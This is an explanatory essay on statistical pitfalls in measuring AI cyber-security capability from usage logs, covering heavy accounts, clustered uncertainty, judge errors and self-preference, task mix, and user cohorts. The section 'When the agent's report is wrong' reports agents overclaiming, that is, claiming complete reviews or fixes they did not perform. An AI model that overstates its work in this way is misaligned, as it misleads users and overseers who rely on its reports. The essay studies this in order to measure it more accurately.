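### Why more sessions do not mean more capability

Successes per account rose from 0.8 to 1.2, so the invented company could announce that its users each achieve 50% more. On the logarithmic split, 55% of that rise comes from running more sessions. An account that runs five sessions instead of four, with the same chance of success each time, is using the product more but is no better at security work. The intensive margin includes this additional use, so it doesn't measure capability.

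Sessions per account can rise because the agent fails more often and users retry. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages per weekly user of ChatGPT had grown within every group of people who signed up around the same time. They attributed this to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities, but a count of messages can't separate these explanations.

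A split can also miss an improvement entirely. Suppose the user who went from five sessions to one when reproducing a flaw had only the last of the five counted as a success. Sessions then fell to a fifth and the success rate rose from 20% to 100%, so the number of successes stayed at one and there is no growth to split.

Of the three factors, only the success rate can measure realized capability. It works as a measure only if the tasks stay comparable, because the rate also rises when users bring easier tasks.

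The shares in a split don't show what caused the growth. The 12% for the success rate doesn't mean that better models caused only 12% of the growth, because a better model can also bring in new users. In the labour model that Blundell and colleagues set out, a person takes a job when the benefit exceeds the fixed cost of working. Using an agent for security work also takes initial effort, such as setting up the tools and learning what to ask for. If a better model makes that effort worthwhile for people who previously stayed away, its effect appears in the split as more accounts. The success rate can also rise without a better model if users learn to write clearer instructions.

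### When a few accounts run most of the sessions

The mean of 5 sessions per account describes typical use only if most accounts are somewhere near it. Suppose that in the first month every account ran about 4 sessions. In the later month, 30 accounts belong to automated systems that start about 100 sessions a day. These invented figures give the same totals as before:

| | First month | Later month, all accounts | Later month, 30 automated accounts | Later month, other accounts |
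|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 29,970 |
| Sessions | 40,000 | 150,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Sessions per account | 4 | 5 | 3,000 | 2 |
| Success rate | 20% | 24% | 30% | 15% |
| Successes | 8,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 9,000 |

Across all accounts, both sessions per account and the success rate rose. But for 99.9% of accounts, sessions per account halved and the success rate fell by a quarter. Without the 30 automated accounts, successes grew from 8,000 to 9,000 instead of to 36,000.

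The company can show this pattern by publishing the median number of sessions per account, which is 2 in the later month, and the share of sessions run by the top 1% of accounts (300 of them), which is about 60%. It should also give its totals with and without the largest accounts, and calculate the success rate in two ways. Pooling all sessions gives 24%, while averaging the accounts' own success rates gives 15%, because this gives every account equal weight.

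The median also has limits. It stays at 1 if more than half the accounts run a single session, however many sessions the others run. It also falls when many occasional users join.

The company should examine its largest accounts one by one and describe them separately, as far as privacy allows, rather than report only figures that exclude them. An automated account might belong to a security firm checking thousands of software libraries or a criminal group scanning for victims, and either could matter more than thousands of people who each ran two sessions.

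### Why uncertainty depends on accounts

A company that counts every session has no sampling error in its totals, but it still needs to know whether a rise in the success rate is general or comes from a few users. Treating the 150,000 sessions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23.8% to 24.2%, which makes the rise from 20% look certain.

The sessions aren't independent, though. The 3,000 sessions of one automated account probably share a scaffold, a kind of target and an operator, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, review the standard method, which allows any amount of similarity within a cluster and assumes independence only between clusters. For a success rate, its formula is approximately:

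standard error = √(sum over accounts of [sessions × (account's success rate − overall rate)]²) ÷ total sessions

Suppose 15 of the automated accounts succeed in 50% of their sessions and the other 15 in 10%, for an average of 30%. The standard error is then about 2.3 percentage points, roughly 20 times the figure from treating sessions as independent. Nearly all of this error comes from those 30 accounts. The 95% interval runs from about 19.5% to 28.5% and includes the first month's 20%. If every other figure were exact, the success rate's share of the growth could range from about −2% to 21%, compared with the 12% calculated earlier.

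Sasaki and Wang also review a version called the *jackknife*, which removes one cluster at a time and recalculates the result. Removing one of the more successful automated accounts lowers the overall success rate from 24% to about 23.5%, while removing an ordinary account barely changes it. The jackknife therefore also helps identify the accounts that most affect the result.

Even these methods can fail when a few clusters are very large. The usual theory requires that the square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the total number of observations, shrink towards zero as the sample grows. In the invented first month this ratio is 0.0004, but in the later month it is 60. Sasaki and Wang found a similar problem in a survey of 4,808 American men grouped by state, 629 of them from California. They show that the standard method fails when cluster sizes follow a power law with an exponent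 below 2, and estimate an exponent of 1.76 for the states.

Under a power law, each doubling of the size threshold reduces the number of clusters above it by the same factor. With an exponent of 2, that factor is four. If 400 accounts ran more than 100 sessions and 160 ran more than 200, the number fell by a factor of only 2.5, so the company should distrust its confidence interval.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) shows that the usual normal approximation fails when some clusters are too large to ignore. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) includes cluster-based intervals for trade data only as a conventional benchmark, because a single very large shock can dominate a cluster's total.

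Sasaki and Wang propose giving large clusters less weight, which produces more accurate intervals in their simulations. But if large accounts in usage records succeed more often than small ones, reducing their weight also changes the success rate the company is estimating, moving it closer to that of a typical account.

The company could more simply describe the 30 automated accounts individually and calculate an interval for the ordinary accounts. Even if both sessions of every ordinary account had the same outcome, the 95% interval for these accounts' success rate would be about 14.6% to 15.4%. The company could then be confident that ordinary accounts succeeded less often than in the first month, although its overall success rate rose.

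## Measuring success when the tasks change

To report that 20% of cyber sessions succeeded in one month and 24% in a later one, the company has to tell from the transcripts which sessions succeeded. It also has to check that the tasks and scoring stayed comparable.

### Judged and verified success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how a company can do this for general coding, and its measures would transfer to cyber work. It covers the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier, from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted, so it had a model classify each transcript as succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or no clear goal. This classification is the study's measure of *judged success*.

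Two more classifiers scored the evidence. One looked for signs of success, such as passing tests, *commits* (saved changes to the code) that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. The other looked for errors, failed tests, retries and complaints. A session counts as a *verified success* if the judge rated it successful and it contains at least one hard signal of success. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

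The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task. Sessions rated novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Novice sessions reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for the others. The more expert sessions were therefore about twice as likely to reach verified success, but less than 20% more likely to reach at least partial success.

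Experts may choose different tasks, so Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, range of estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group (software-related or not). Even with these controls, a user whose session went badly may have been rated less expert for that reason. The model rated expertise from the transcript of that same session, partly by checking whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around.

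Anthropic compared users within the same month. To track realized capability, an analyst would instead compare months, holding the kind of work, its value and the user's expertise fixed. The study gives some indication of what this would show. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose over the seven months for people inside and outside software occupations. The estimated value of the average session also rose, by 27%. More valuable tasks are probably harder on average, so easier work is unlikely to explain the higher success rates. But the mix of work changed in other ways too. For example, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

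The study excludes non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent without a person typing. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. In the example with 30 automated accounts, the same exclusion would remove 60% of the invented company's cyber sessions.

The verified success rate can also rise because sessions leave more evidence of success. Suppose 40% of sessions actually succeed in each of two months. In the first month, half of those successes leave hard evidence, so the verified rate is 20%. In the second, a newer agent runs the tests without being asked, so 60% of successes leave hard evidence and the verified rate rises to 24%. The rate also depends on how often users report success. People in management occupations had the highest verified success rate in code-producing sessions, and Anthropic suggests that they may simply be more likely to say when they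 got what they asked for.

### Hard evidence in security work

Security work produces its own kinds of hard evidence. The last column of the table is a judgement about how agents work rather than a measurement.

| Result | Evidence | How often a transcript would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced crash | The program's error output after the agent runs the malformed file | Usually, if the agent runs the program itself |
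| Exploit that works in a test system | Output from the test machine, such as a protected file the agent could not otherwise read | Often, if the agent can reach the test system |
| Patch that stops the crash | The same malformed file no longer crashes the program, and its tests still pass | Usually, if the agent repeats the original check |
| Accepted patch | The maintainer adds the change to the official code | Rarely, because the decision usually comes later |
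| Review that finds no flaw | A record of what the agent examined | Only in part, because the record can't prove that no flaw exists |

Chat sessions that only give advice leave none of this evidence. If security users moved from the chat site to a coding agent, the verified success rate would rise even if they achieved no more than before, so the company should calculate the rate separately for each product surface.

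The number of accepted patches also depends on how quickly maintainers can work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks of the company's Project Glasswing, and that patching, rather than finding flaws, has become the bottleneck. The share of sessions leading to an accepted patch could stay flat even if users got much better at finding flaws. Public vulnerability records can later confirm some results that are unclear from a transcript.

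Hard evidence can also mislead. An agent may write a small test program and crash that instead of the image library, or its exploit may work only because the test system's protections are switched off. To count these cases correctly, the judge has to check what the agent ran and against which target.

A commit is even weaker evidence. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that open-source developers had chosen to publish. A model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, and people who rated 100 sessions gave similar scores. But only 59.4% of the agents' code survived into commits.

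The researchers ran a security scanner before and after each commit. The scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. A committed security fix can therefore contain a new flaw. The company could scan each fix before counting it as a verified success, although an automated scan won't catch every flaw.

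Success is hardest to measure in reviews that find nothing. If the image library is sound, a careful review with no findings is what its maintainer wants, but it produces no crash or exploit, so a verified rate that relies on those will undercount this defensive work. The company could publish a separate figure for reviews, such as the share in which the agent examined all the code the user named.

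### When the agent's report is wrong

The company can't take that share from the agent's closing message, because agents can *overclaim*, or report more work than they did. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had read less than a tenth of the material they were reviewing claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The judge has to compare the claim with the record of files the agent opened.

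Unsupported claims are common in everyday coding too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Among 339 such claims from cases where a user objected and the agent admitted the problem, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed missing database tables, but its code skipped every instruction for creating them. The user discovered this only after restarting the server.

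The 37% counts every report with at least one unsupported detail, so it is not a failure rate. The figure depends heavily on the definition. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. At either rate, a judge that accepts "the exploit works" without looking for the output will count some failures as successes.

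Judges also miss real successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared several judges with expert labels on 292 recorded runs by web-browsing agents, of which 32% had succeeded. A judge's *precision* is the share of its "success" labels that are right, and *recall* is another name for its sensitivity, here to real successes. The general-purpose language models had a precision of 77–89% but a recall of only 35–65%. These two figures determine the success rate that a judge reports:

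reported success rate = true success rate × recall ÷ precision

A judge with 50% recall and 80% precision would report a success rate of 20% for these runs, when the actual rate is 32%. Kev-4B, a small model built for making decisions, had 88% recall and 65.3% precision, so it would report about 43%. A company that switched from the first judge to Kev-4B would see its measured success rate more than double on the same runs. The judges worked from shortened text versions of web pages, without screenshots, which may explain some of the missed successes. Coding transcripts often contain more of the outcome, so these error rates may not apply to them.

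The company can correct for such errors with expert-labelled sessions, as it does for the count of cyber sessions, but experts also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of people who watched the same recordings of phone-operating agents agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

### Separating better results from easier tasks

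Even with a perfect judge of success, the overall success rate can't show whether users got better results on comparable work, because it also depends on the *task mix*, meaning the shares of easy and hard tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes Anthropic's analysis of one million chat conversations and one million API transcripts from November 2025, which found that success fell as tasks became more complex.

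Suppose the invented company sorts its cyber sessions into easy and hard tasks. An easy task is reproducing a crash from a report that includes the malformed file. A hard task is finding an unknown flaw and writing a working exploit for it. The table shows the first month and two possible versions of the later month.

| | First month | Later month, easier tasks | Later month, better results |
|---|---|---|---|
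| Easy tasks as a share of sessions | 60% | 76% | 40% |
| Success on easy tasks | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Success on hard tasks | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall success | 20% | 24% | 20.4% |

With easier tasks, the overall rate rises by four points although users do no better on either kind of task. With better results, success on hard tasks doubles and success on easy ones rises by a fifth, yet the overall rate barely changes because most sessions now involve hard tasks. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

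Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating these effects in 1955, for comparing the rates of two populations. Her split has two parts:

rate effect = sum over task types of (average share × change in success rate)

mix effect = sum over task types of (average success rate × change in share)

The averages are taken over the two months. When tasks get easier, the success rate for each task type doesn't change, so the rate effect is zero. The mix effect is 30 × 0.16 − 5 × 0.16 = 4 points, which is the whole rise. In the version with better results, the average share of each task type is 50%, so the rate effect is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 points. The mix effect is 33 × (−0.20) + 7.5 × 0.20 = −5.1 points. The two effects add up to the rise of 0.4 points.

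The company can also reweight every month to the same mix of tasks. With the first month's mix of 60% easy tasks, the later month in the version with better results would have an overall rate of 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 10 = 25.6%, which is 5.6 points above the first month's 20%. With the later month's mix of 40% easy tasks, the first month's rate would have been 15%, which is 5.4 points below the later month's 20.4%. Kitagawa's rate effect of 5.5 points is the average of these two differences, and is also the Shapley value for this case.

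A fixed mix works well for a monthly chart, because readers can follow one number as long as the company recalculates past months whenever it changes the weights. Vaupel and Canudas Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* gives a general formula for splitting a continuous change into these two components and applies it to measures such as the average age at childbearing.

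Reweighting becomes unreliable when a task type is rare. Suppose a later month has only 100 hard sessions, of which 5 succeed. The 95% Wilson interval for the hard success rate runs from about 2% to 11%. If the fixed mix gives hard tasks 40% of the weight and easy tasks still succeed 30% of the time, this uncertainty alone means the overall rate could be anywhere from 18.9% to 22.5%. A completely new task type has no earlier success rate to compare with, so the company should report it separately.

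The mix effect can reflect a better model. Users may start giving the agent exploit writing because it can now do some of it, and a fixed-mix rate leaves out this shift. The company should therefore publish the mix along with the reweighted rate. The mix can also shift in different directions in different products. The estimated value of tasks rose in Claude Code, but Anthropic's March Economic Index report found that the average chat conversation involved a slightly lower-wage task than before.

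### Success on Anthropic's hardest internal tasks

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used Claude to sort internal users' Claude Code sessions into four levels of complexity and judge whether each one succeeded. Anthropic reported that the success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled from August to December 2025. Over the same period, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

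According to Anthropic, success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary of the same data, puts success on trivial tasks at under 80% in September 2025 and about 90% in May 2026. A team that switched from only trivial tasks in September to only the most open-ended ones in May would have seen almost no rise in its overall success rate, despite large gains on both kinds of task.

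Results by difficulty level can still hide a change in the mix of tasks within a level. Suppose half of the invented company's hard tasks have a 10% success rate and the other half never succeed, for an average of 5%. If users stop attempting the half that never succeed, the success rate on hard tasks doubles to 10% even though the AI hasn't improved. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can make its rates fluctuate in the short term.

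Such a shift could in principle explain a doubling. It is less likely to explain a gain of 50 points, because the open-ended tasks in May would have to be very different from those in November. The gain is probably mostly real, but it was measured among an AI developer's employees, who can use some models before release.

The more recent figures also use a different definition of success from the customer study. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. If a security tester corrects the agent once and then obtains a working exploit, the session counts as a failure, even though the tester got what they wanted. The definition measures how well the agent works alone, which is only part of realized capability.

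### Grading difficulty without using the outcome

A full transcript includes the result, which can bias how sessions are sorted into easy and hard. The same task looks hard when an agent struggles with it for three hours and easy when a better agent finishes it in five minutes.

In an extreme case, all 1,000 tasks in each month are equally difficult, and the old model solves 200 while the new one solves 240. If a grader calls every solved task easy and every unsolved one hard, the success rate will be 100% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones in both months. The Kitagawa split would then attribute the whole four-point rise in the overall success rate to an easier mix of tasks, when it came entirely from the model.

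To avoid this, the company should give the grader only what existed before the agent started: the user's first request, the files and the description of the target. It should withhold the date and the model's name. For cyber sessions, the company could write rules about features visible at the start, such as whether the user supplied a malformed file, whether the source code is available, and whether the flaw is already public.

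This restriction makes the grades somewhat less accurate. A first request can be as short as "why does this crash?", and the difficulty may become clear only during the work. The grader can label these sessions "unclear", and the company should then report how many there are.

Estimated human time is another possible scale for difficulty. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, had a model read transcripts and estimate how long the work would have taken a person (*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, 2026). The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. An error of that size is enough to move many tasks from one difficulty level to the next. The check covered only 34 samples, and METR did not explicitly validate how well the model detected success. The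 model also read transcripts of work already done, so the method would need adapting to keep the outcome from influencing the difficulty estimate.

In its customer study, Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace and calibrated the estimates against real job postings. The estimates were coarse, so it used them mainly for comparisons over time. Price is a doubtful measure of difficulty in security work, because clients may pay a lot to have someone check a critical system quickly, even if the check is routine.

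Random grading errors can make a shift toward easier tasks look like better success. In the version of the later month where tasks get easier but success within each group doesn't improve, suppose the grader puts one task in five in the wrong group. The measured success rate for tasks graded as hard would rise from 11.8% in the first month to 16.0% in the later month, because more of them would actually be easy. The Kitagawa split would then attribute about 2.7 points of the four-point rise in overall success to better success within groups, although the true rate effect is zero.

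The company should therefore have experts grade a sample from each month, estimate how often the grader is wrong, and repeat the split with those errors corrected. More difficulty levels help reveal changes within a group, but they also add boundaries where the grader can make mistakes.

### When a model judges its own family

In Anthropic's studies, Claude models judge Claude's work. Language models sometimes rate their own output, or that of related models, more favourably than it deserves. This *self-preference* could raise the success rate a company reports for its products.

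Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on programming problems with unit tests that gave objective answers. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked a failed test as passed, and compared the rate for its own code with the rate for code from unrelated models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 1.78 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it judged 97% of all tests correctly, so its errors were rare overall.

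Suppose a judge model passes every real success and 4% of failures by unrelated models. At Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratio, it would also pass about 7% of its own failures. If 20% of each model's sessions really succeed, the measured success rate would be 23.2% for an unrelated model and 25.7% for the judge itself.

A constant bias of this kind raises the measured success rate without changing its trend much. The trend becomes unreliable when the bias changes, for instance because the company upgrades the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in GPT models, but almost none in the weaker Claude-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. If a company replaced its judge with a newer model from the same family, part of an apparent rise in success could come from the new judge's stronger self-preference.

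Removing the model's name from the transcript is unlikely to solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the model's identity removed only about 8% of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiment with four families of open-weight models, text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to the judge, and this predictability was closely associated with the judge's preference for that text.

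The same experiment shows how to measure the bias. A judge may often prefer its own family because that family gives better answers, so the researchers held the judged family fixed and changed the judge. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three judges. The simpler comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families, mostly reflected which family was stronger.

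In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no meaningful preference for their own model families when they graded answers against detailed written criteria. The test included only one model from each family, so it can't rule out the bias in general. Pombal and colleagues did find a bias, even with specific criteria. Clear criteria are useful, but the company still has to test its own judge for this bias.

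Anthropic ran one such test on a different task. It asked Claude models to suggest the next step in research sessions at moments when the researcher's own choice had led to a detour, and a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge clearly didn't favour Claude automatically, but a smaller bias could still have affected both results.

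For cyber sessions, the company could have a judge from another model family label the same stored samples its own judge labeled each month. An open-weight judge running on the company's own machines would avoid sending customers' transcripts to a competitor. If the measured success rate is three points higher with the company's judge than with the outside judge in both months, the bias is unlikely to explain a rise from 20% to 24%. If the gap grows from three points to six, most of the rise is in doubt. Experts should then examine the sessions on which the judges disagree, because the outside judge may instead be missing successes that the newer agent reaches in unfamiliar ways.

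## Following the same users over time

The invented company's success rate can rise from 20% to 24% without any user getting better results, because the later month includes different people. At least 20,000 of that month's 30,000 cyber accounts were not among the first month's 10,000. To learn whether users improved, the company has to follow the same accounts from one month to the next.

### Building a cohort of cyber users

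A *cohort* is a group of accounts chosen by starting date and followed over time. For example, the company could take every account that started in the same quarter, then count its cyber sessions and measure its success rate each month afterwards. Newcomers can't change the average because no account can join the cohort later. An account's *tenure* is how long it has used the product, measured in time or in sessions.

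The starting date can be the day the account signed up or the day of its first cyber session. A sign-up date is exact and doesn't depend on a classifier. But only 1% of the company's accounts did cyber work in the first month, so a cohort of 100,000 sign-ups might contain about 1,000 cyber users. Others may start security work after a year of using the product for something else, which would increase the cohort's cyber sessions even if its existing cyber users did no more than before. Sign-up cohorts are therefore better for measuring how security work spreads among existing customers than for measuring how well people do it.

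Measuring each account from its first cyber session puts all members of the cohort at the same point in their security work with the product. However, the classifier can mistake ordinary sessions for cyber sessions. At a specificity of 99%, an account that runs 100 ordinary coding sessions has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, so the cohort would include many heavy users who have never done security work. Requiring two flagged sessions lowers the chance of including such an account to 26%. Everyone in the cohort has then come back at least once by definition, so the company should start measuring only after the second flagged session.

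Long-time users can also look like beginners. If the company began labelling sessions in January, a professional tester with a year of experience would appear to have their first cyber session in January. To avoid this, the company can label older sessions too, or include only accounts that signed up after labelling began.

The company also has to decide how to count members of the original group who stop running cyber sessions. Suppose 1,000 accounts run 4 cyber sessions each in their first month, and in the same month a year later 500 of them run 6 each and the rest run none. Sessions per active account have risen by 50%, but sessions per original member have fallen from 4 to 3. The first figure can rise because light users left. The company should publish both figures and record whether each missing member was banned, closed the account, or still uses the product for other work.

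### Growth within every ChatGPT cohort

The ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard grouped consumer accounts by sign-up date. Messages grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025. Much of this growth came from new accounts, but older accounts contributed too. Messages from the first cohort declined somewhat during 2023, began growing again in late 2024, and had reached their highest level by the time of the study.

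Daily messages per weekly user rose within every sign-up cohort, which the researchers credited to both better models and users discovering new uses. Earlier cohorts also consistently sent more messages per user than later ones.

In the first cohort at least, the members who stayed or returned sent more messages. The rise in the figure per user doesn't establish this by itself, because that figure includes only active members and could have risen because light users quit. But the cohort's total also reached a record, and a fixed group's total doesn't rise when people leave.

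Users can also change what they ask for over time. In the same study, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes within each cohort rather than to different people joining. A company that follows a fixed cohort of users therefore still has to account for changes in their tasks.

Averages across all users can hide changes among established users. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March. The number of weekly users had roughly tripled in the year to November. If newcomers still used ChatGPT less than established users did, use among established users could have grown by much more than 6%.

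### Calendar date, start date and tenure

Better models become available on particular dates, while users discover new uses as their tenure grows. In a cohort, the two advance together:

calendar date = start date + tenure

Demographers have the same problem with age, year and date of birth. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification* distinguishes three kinds of effect. *Age effects*, such as declining heart health, come with getting older. *Period effects*, such as higher death rates during a war, come with calendar time. *Cohort effects* are differences between generations that neither age nor calendar time explains, often caused by shared formative experiences. For users of an AI product, tenure takes the place of age.

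These invented success rates are for accounts that started in three different months:

| Accounts that started in | Success in January | Success in April | Success in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| April | | 20% | 23% |
| July | | | 20% |

Two explanations match every number in the table. The first is that users gain one percentage point for each month of practice, while the models stay the same. The second is that users learn nothing, better models add one point a month for everybody, and each month's newcomers are one point less successful than the previous month's newcomers are on the same date. The second is plausible because the first people to adopt a technical product are often more skilled than those who follow.

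Algebra shows why the table can't decide between them. Let *p* be the monthly effect of calendar date, *t* the effect of tenure and *c* the effect of starting a month later:

success rate = constant + p × date + t × tenure + c × start

Replacing the date with start plus tenure gives:

success rate = constant + (p + t) × tenure + (p + c) × start

The data determine only the two sums, which in the table are p + t = 1 and p + c = 0. The first analyst chose t = 1 and set the other two to zero, while the second chose p = 1, t = 0 and c = −1. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* states the general rule that adding any number to both the age and cohort slopes, and subtracting it from the period slope, leaves the fit unchanged. Collecting more accounts or more months of data doesn't solve this.

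Only straight-line trends have this problem, because comparing cohorts can show whether a bend in the trend follows the date or the users' tenure. If success in all three cohorts jumps in the same week, the cause is probably something that happened that week. If each cohort improves faster after its third month, whatever the date, tenure is the more likely cause. A bend in one cohort isn't enough to tell, because it falls at both a particular date and a particular tenure.

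The company needs an assumption to separate the straight-line trends. It could assume that newcomers are equally skilled every month, which sets *c* to zero and means the first analyst is right. It can partly test this by grading the expertise in each cohort's first requests. If later cohorts start out less skilled, better models probably account for some of the earlier cohorts' gains.

### Experienced users in a single week

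Comparing users on one date seems to avoid the problem, because everyone has access to the same range of models. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) did this with conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 with further controls for model, use case and country.

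The controls make it unlikely that experienced users succeeded more often only because they chose different tasks. But on a single date, the users with the longest tenure are also those who started earliest. In the July column of the invented table, each extra month of tenure goes with one more point of success, which fits both analysts' explanations. Anthropic suggests that users may learn by doing, but also says that early adopters may be more technical. It found, for example, that people who had signed up a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal purposes, compared with 44% for the newest users.

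Anthropic also names survivorship bias as a possible explanation, because it did not observe people who had signed up and left. Suppose half the users in a new cohort succeed in 30% of their sessions and the other half in 10%, for an average of 20%. Six months later, 80% of the more successful half remain but only 20% of the others. The remaining users average 26%, so they seem to have improved by six percentage points compared with a new cohort at 20%, although none of them has improved.

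These dropout rates are extreme, but they show that selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one Anthropic found. Anthropic can correct for this by comparing the remaining members with their own earlier results. In this example, their rate was also 26% at the start.

### What changes after hundreds of sessions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured users' tenure by their number of sessions. In Claude Code, users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

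Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns*, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as users moving from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks that need more human input.

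Neither trend measures success. A user who auto-approves everything may get a working exploit or hours of useless output, so a rise in auto-approval doesn't show that users achieve more.

The comparison also includes different people at different session counts. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Only very heavy users could do that, while the group with few sessions includes ordinary users. The heavy users may have let the agent run freely from the beginning. Anthropic could check this by measuring how often the accounts that eventually reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50.

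Product settings affect these figures too. During the study, new users had to approve actions by default, which kept the starting auto-approval rate low. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans have started without that requirement since 14 August 2026, unless the user or team has set a different default. Later auto-approval rates are therefore much weaker evidence of users' choices.

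The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If existing users auto-approved 40% of their sessions, an equal number of newcomers auto-approved 20%, and everyone ran the same number of sessions, the overall rate would fall from 40% to 30% without anyone changing their behaviour.

Anthropic measured how long the agent works without stopping. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, but have declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suspects this is partly because the user base became larger and more varied, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Following the users who were already active in January would help separate these explanations. If their longest turns kept getting longer while the overall figure fell, newcomers would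 be the likely cause. The later study of expertise in Claude Code would be poorly suited to this comparison because Anthropic analysed fewer than two sessions per person.

### Users who arrive and users who leave

The invented company can measure how arrivals and departures affected its success rate. Suppose every account ran 4 sessions in the first month and 5 in the later month. Each group's share of accounts then equals its share of sessions.

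| Group | Accounts | Success in first month | Success in later month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 6,000 | 26% | 30% |
| Leavers | 4,000 | 11% | |
| Newcomers | 24,000 | | 22.5% |
| Overall | 10,000, then 30,000 | 20% | 24% |

Here a stayer is an account with cyber sessions in both months. A newcomer may have used the product for years without doing security work, and a leaver may still use it for something else.

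Economists have a similar problem when weak firms close and new ones open, because an industry's average productivity can change even if no firm changes. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split such a change into three parts. Applied to success rates, the formulas are:

stayers = their later rate − their first rate

entry = newcomers' share of later sessions × (newcomers' rate − stayers' later rate)

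exit = leavers' share of first-month sessions × (stayers' first rate − leavers' rate)

The stayers contribute 30 − 26 = +4 points. Entry contributes 0.8 × (22.5 − 30) = −6 points, because newcomers succeed less often than stayers. Exit contributes 0.4 × (26 − 11) = +6 points, because the leavers lowered the first month's average. These add up to the overall rise of 4 points.

The stayers' part is the change the company would have recorded by counting only accounts active in both months. The overall rate rose by the same amount only because the effects of entry and exit happened to cancel out. If the newcomers had succeeded at 17.5%, the overall rate would have stayed at 20% despite the same improvement among stayers.

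Two older methods compare all three groups with a single reference rate. Griliches and Regev used the average of the overall rates in the two periods, here 22%, while Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan used the first period's overall rate, here 20%. They give very different results for the same accounts:

| Method | Stayers | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melitz and Polanec | +4.0 | −6.0 | +6.0 |
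| Griliches and Regev | −0.8 | +0.4 | +4.4 |
| Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan | −1.6 | +2.0 | +3.6 |

The older methods count newcomers as raising the success rate, even though newcomers succeed less often than stayers in the same month. Because the stayers' share of sessions fell from 60% to 20%, these methods also give stayers a negative contribution, even though the stayers improved. The newer split is clearly better for judging whether existing users got better results.

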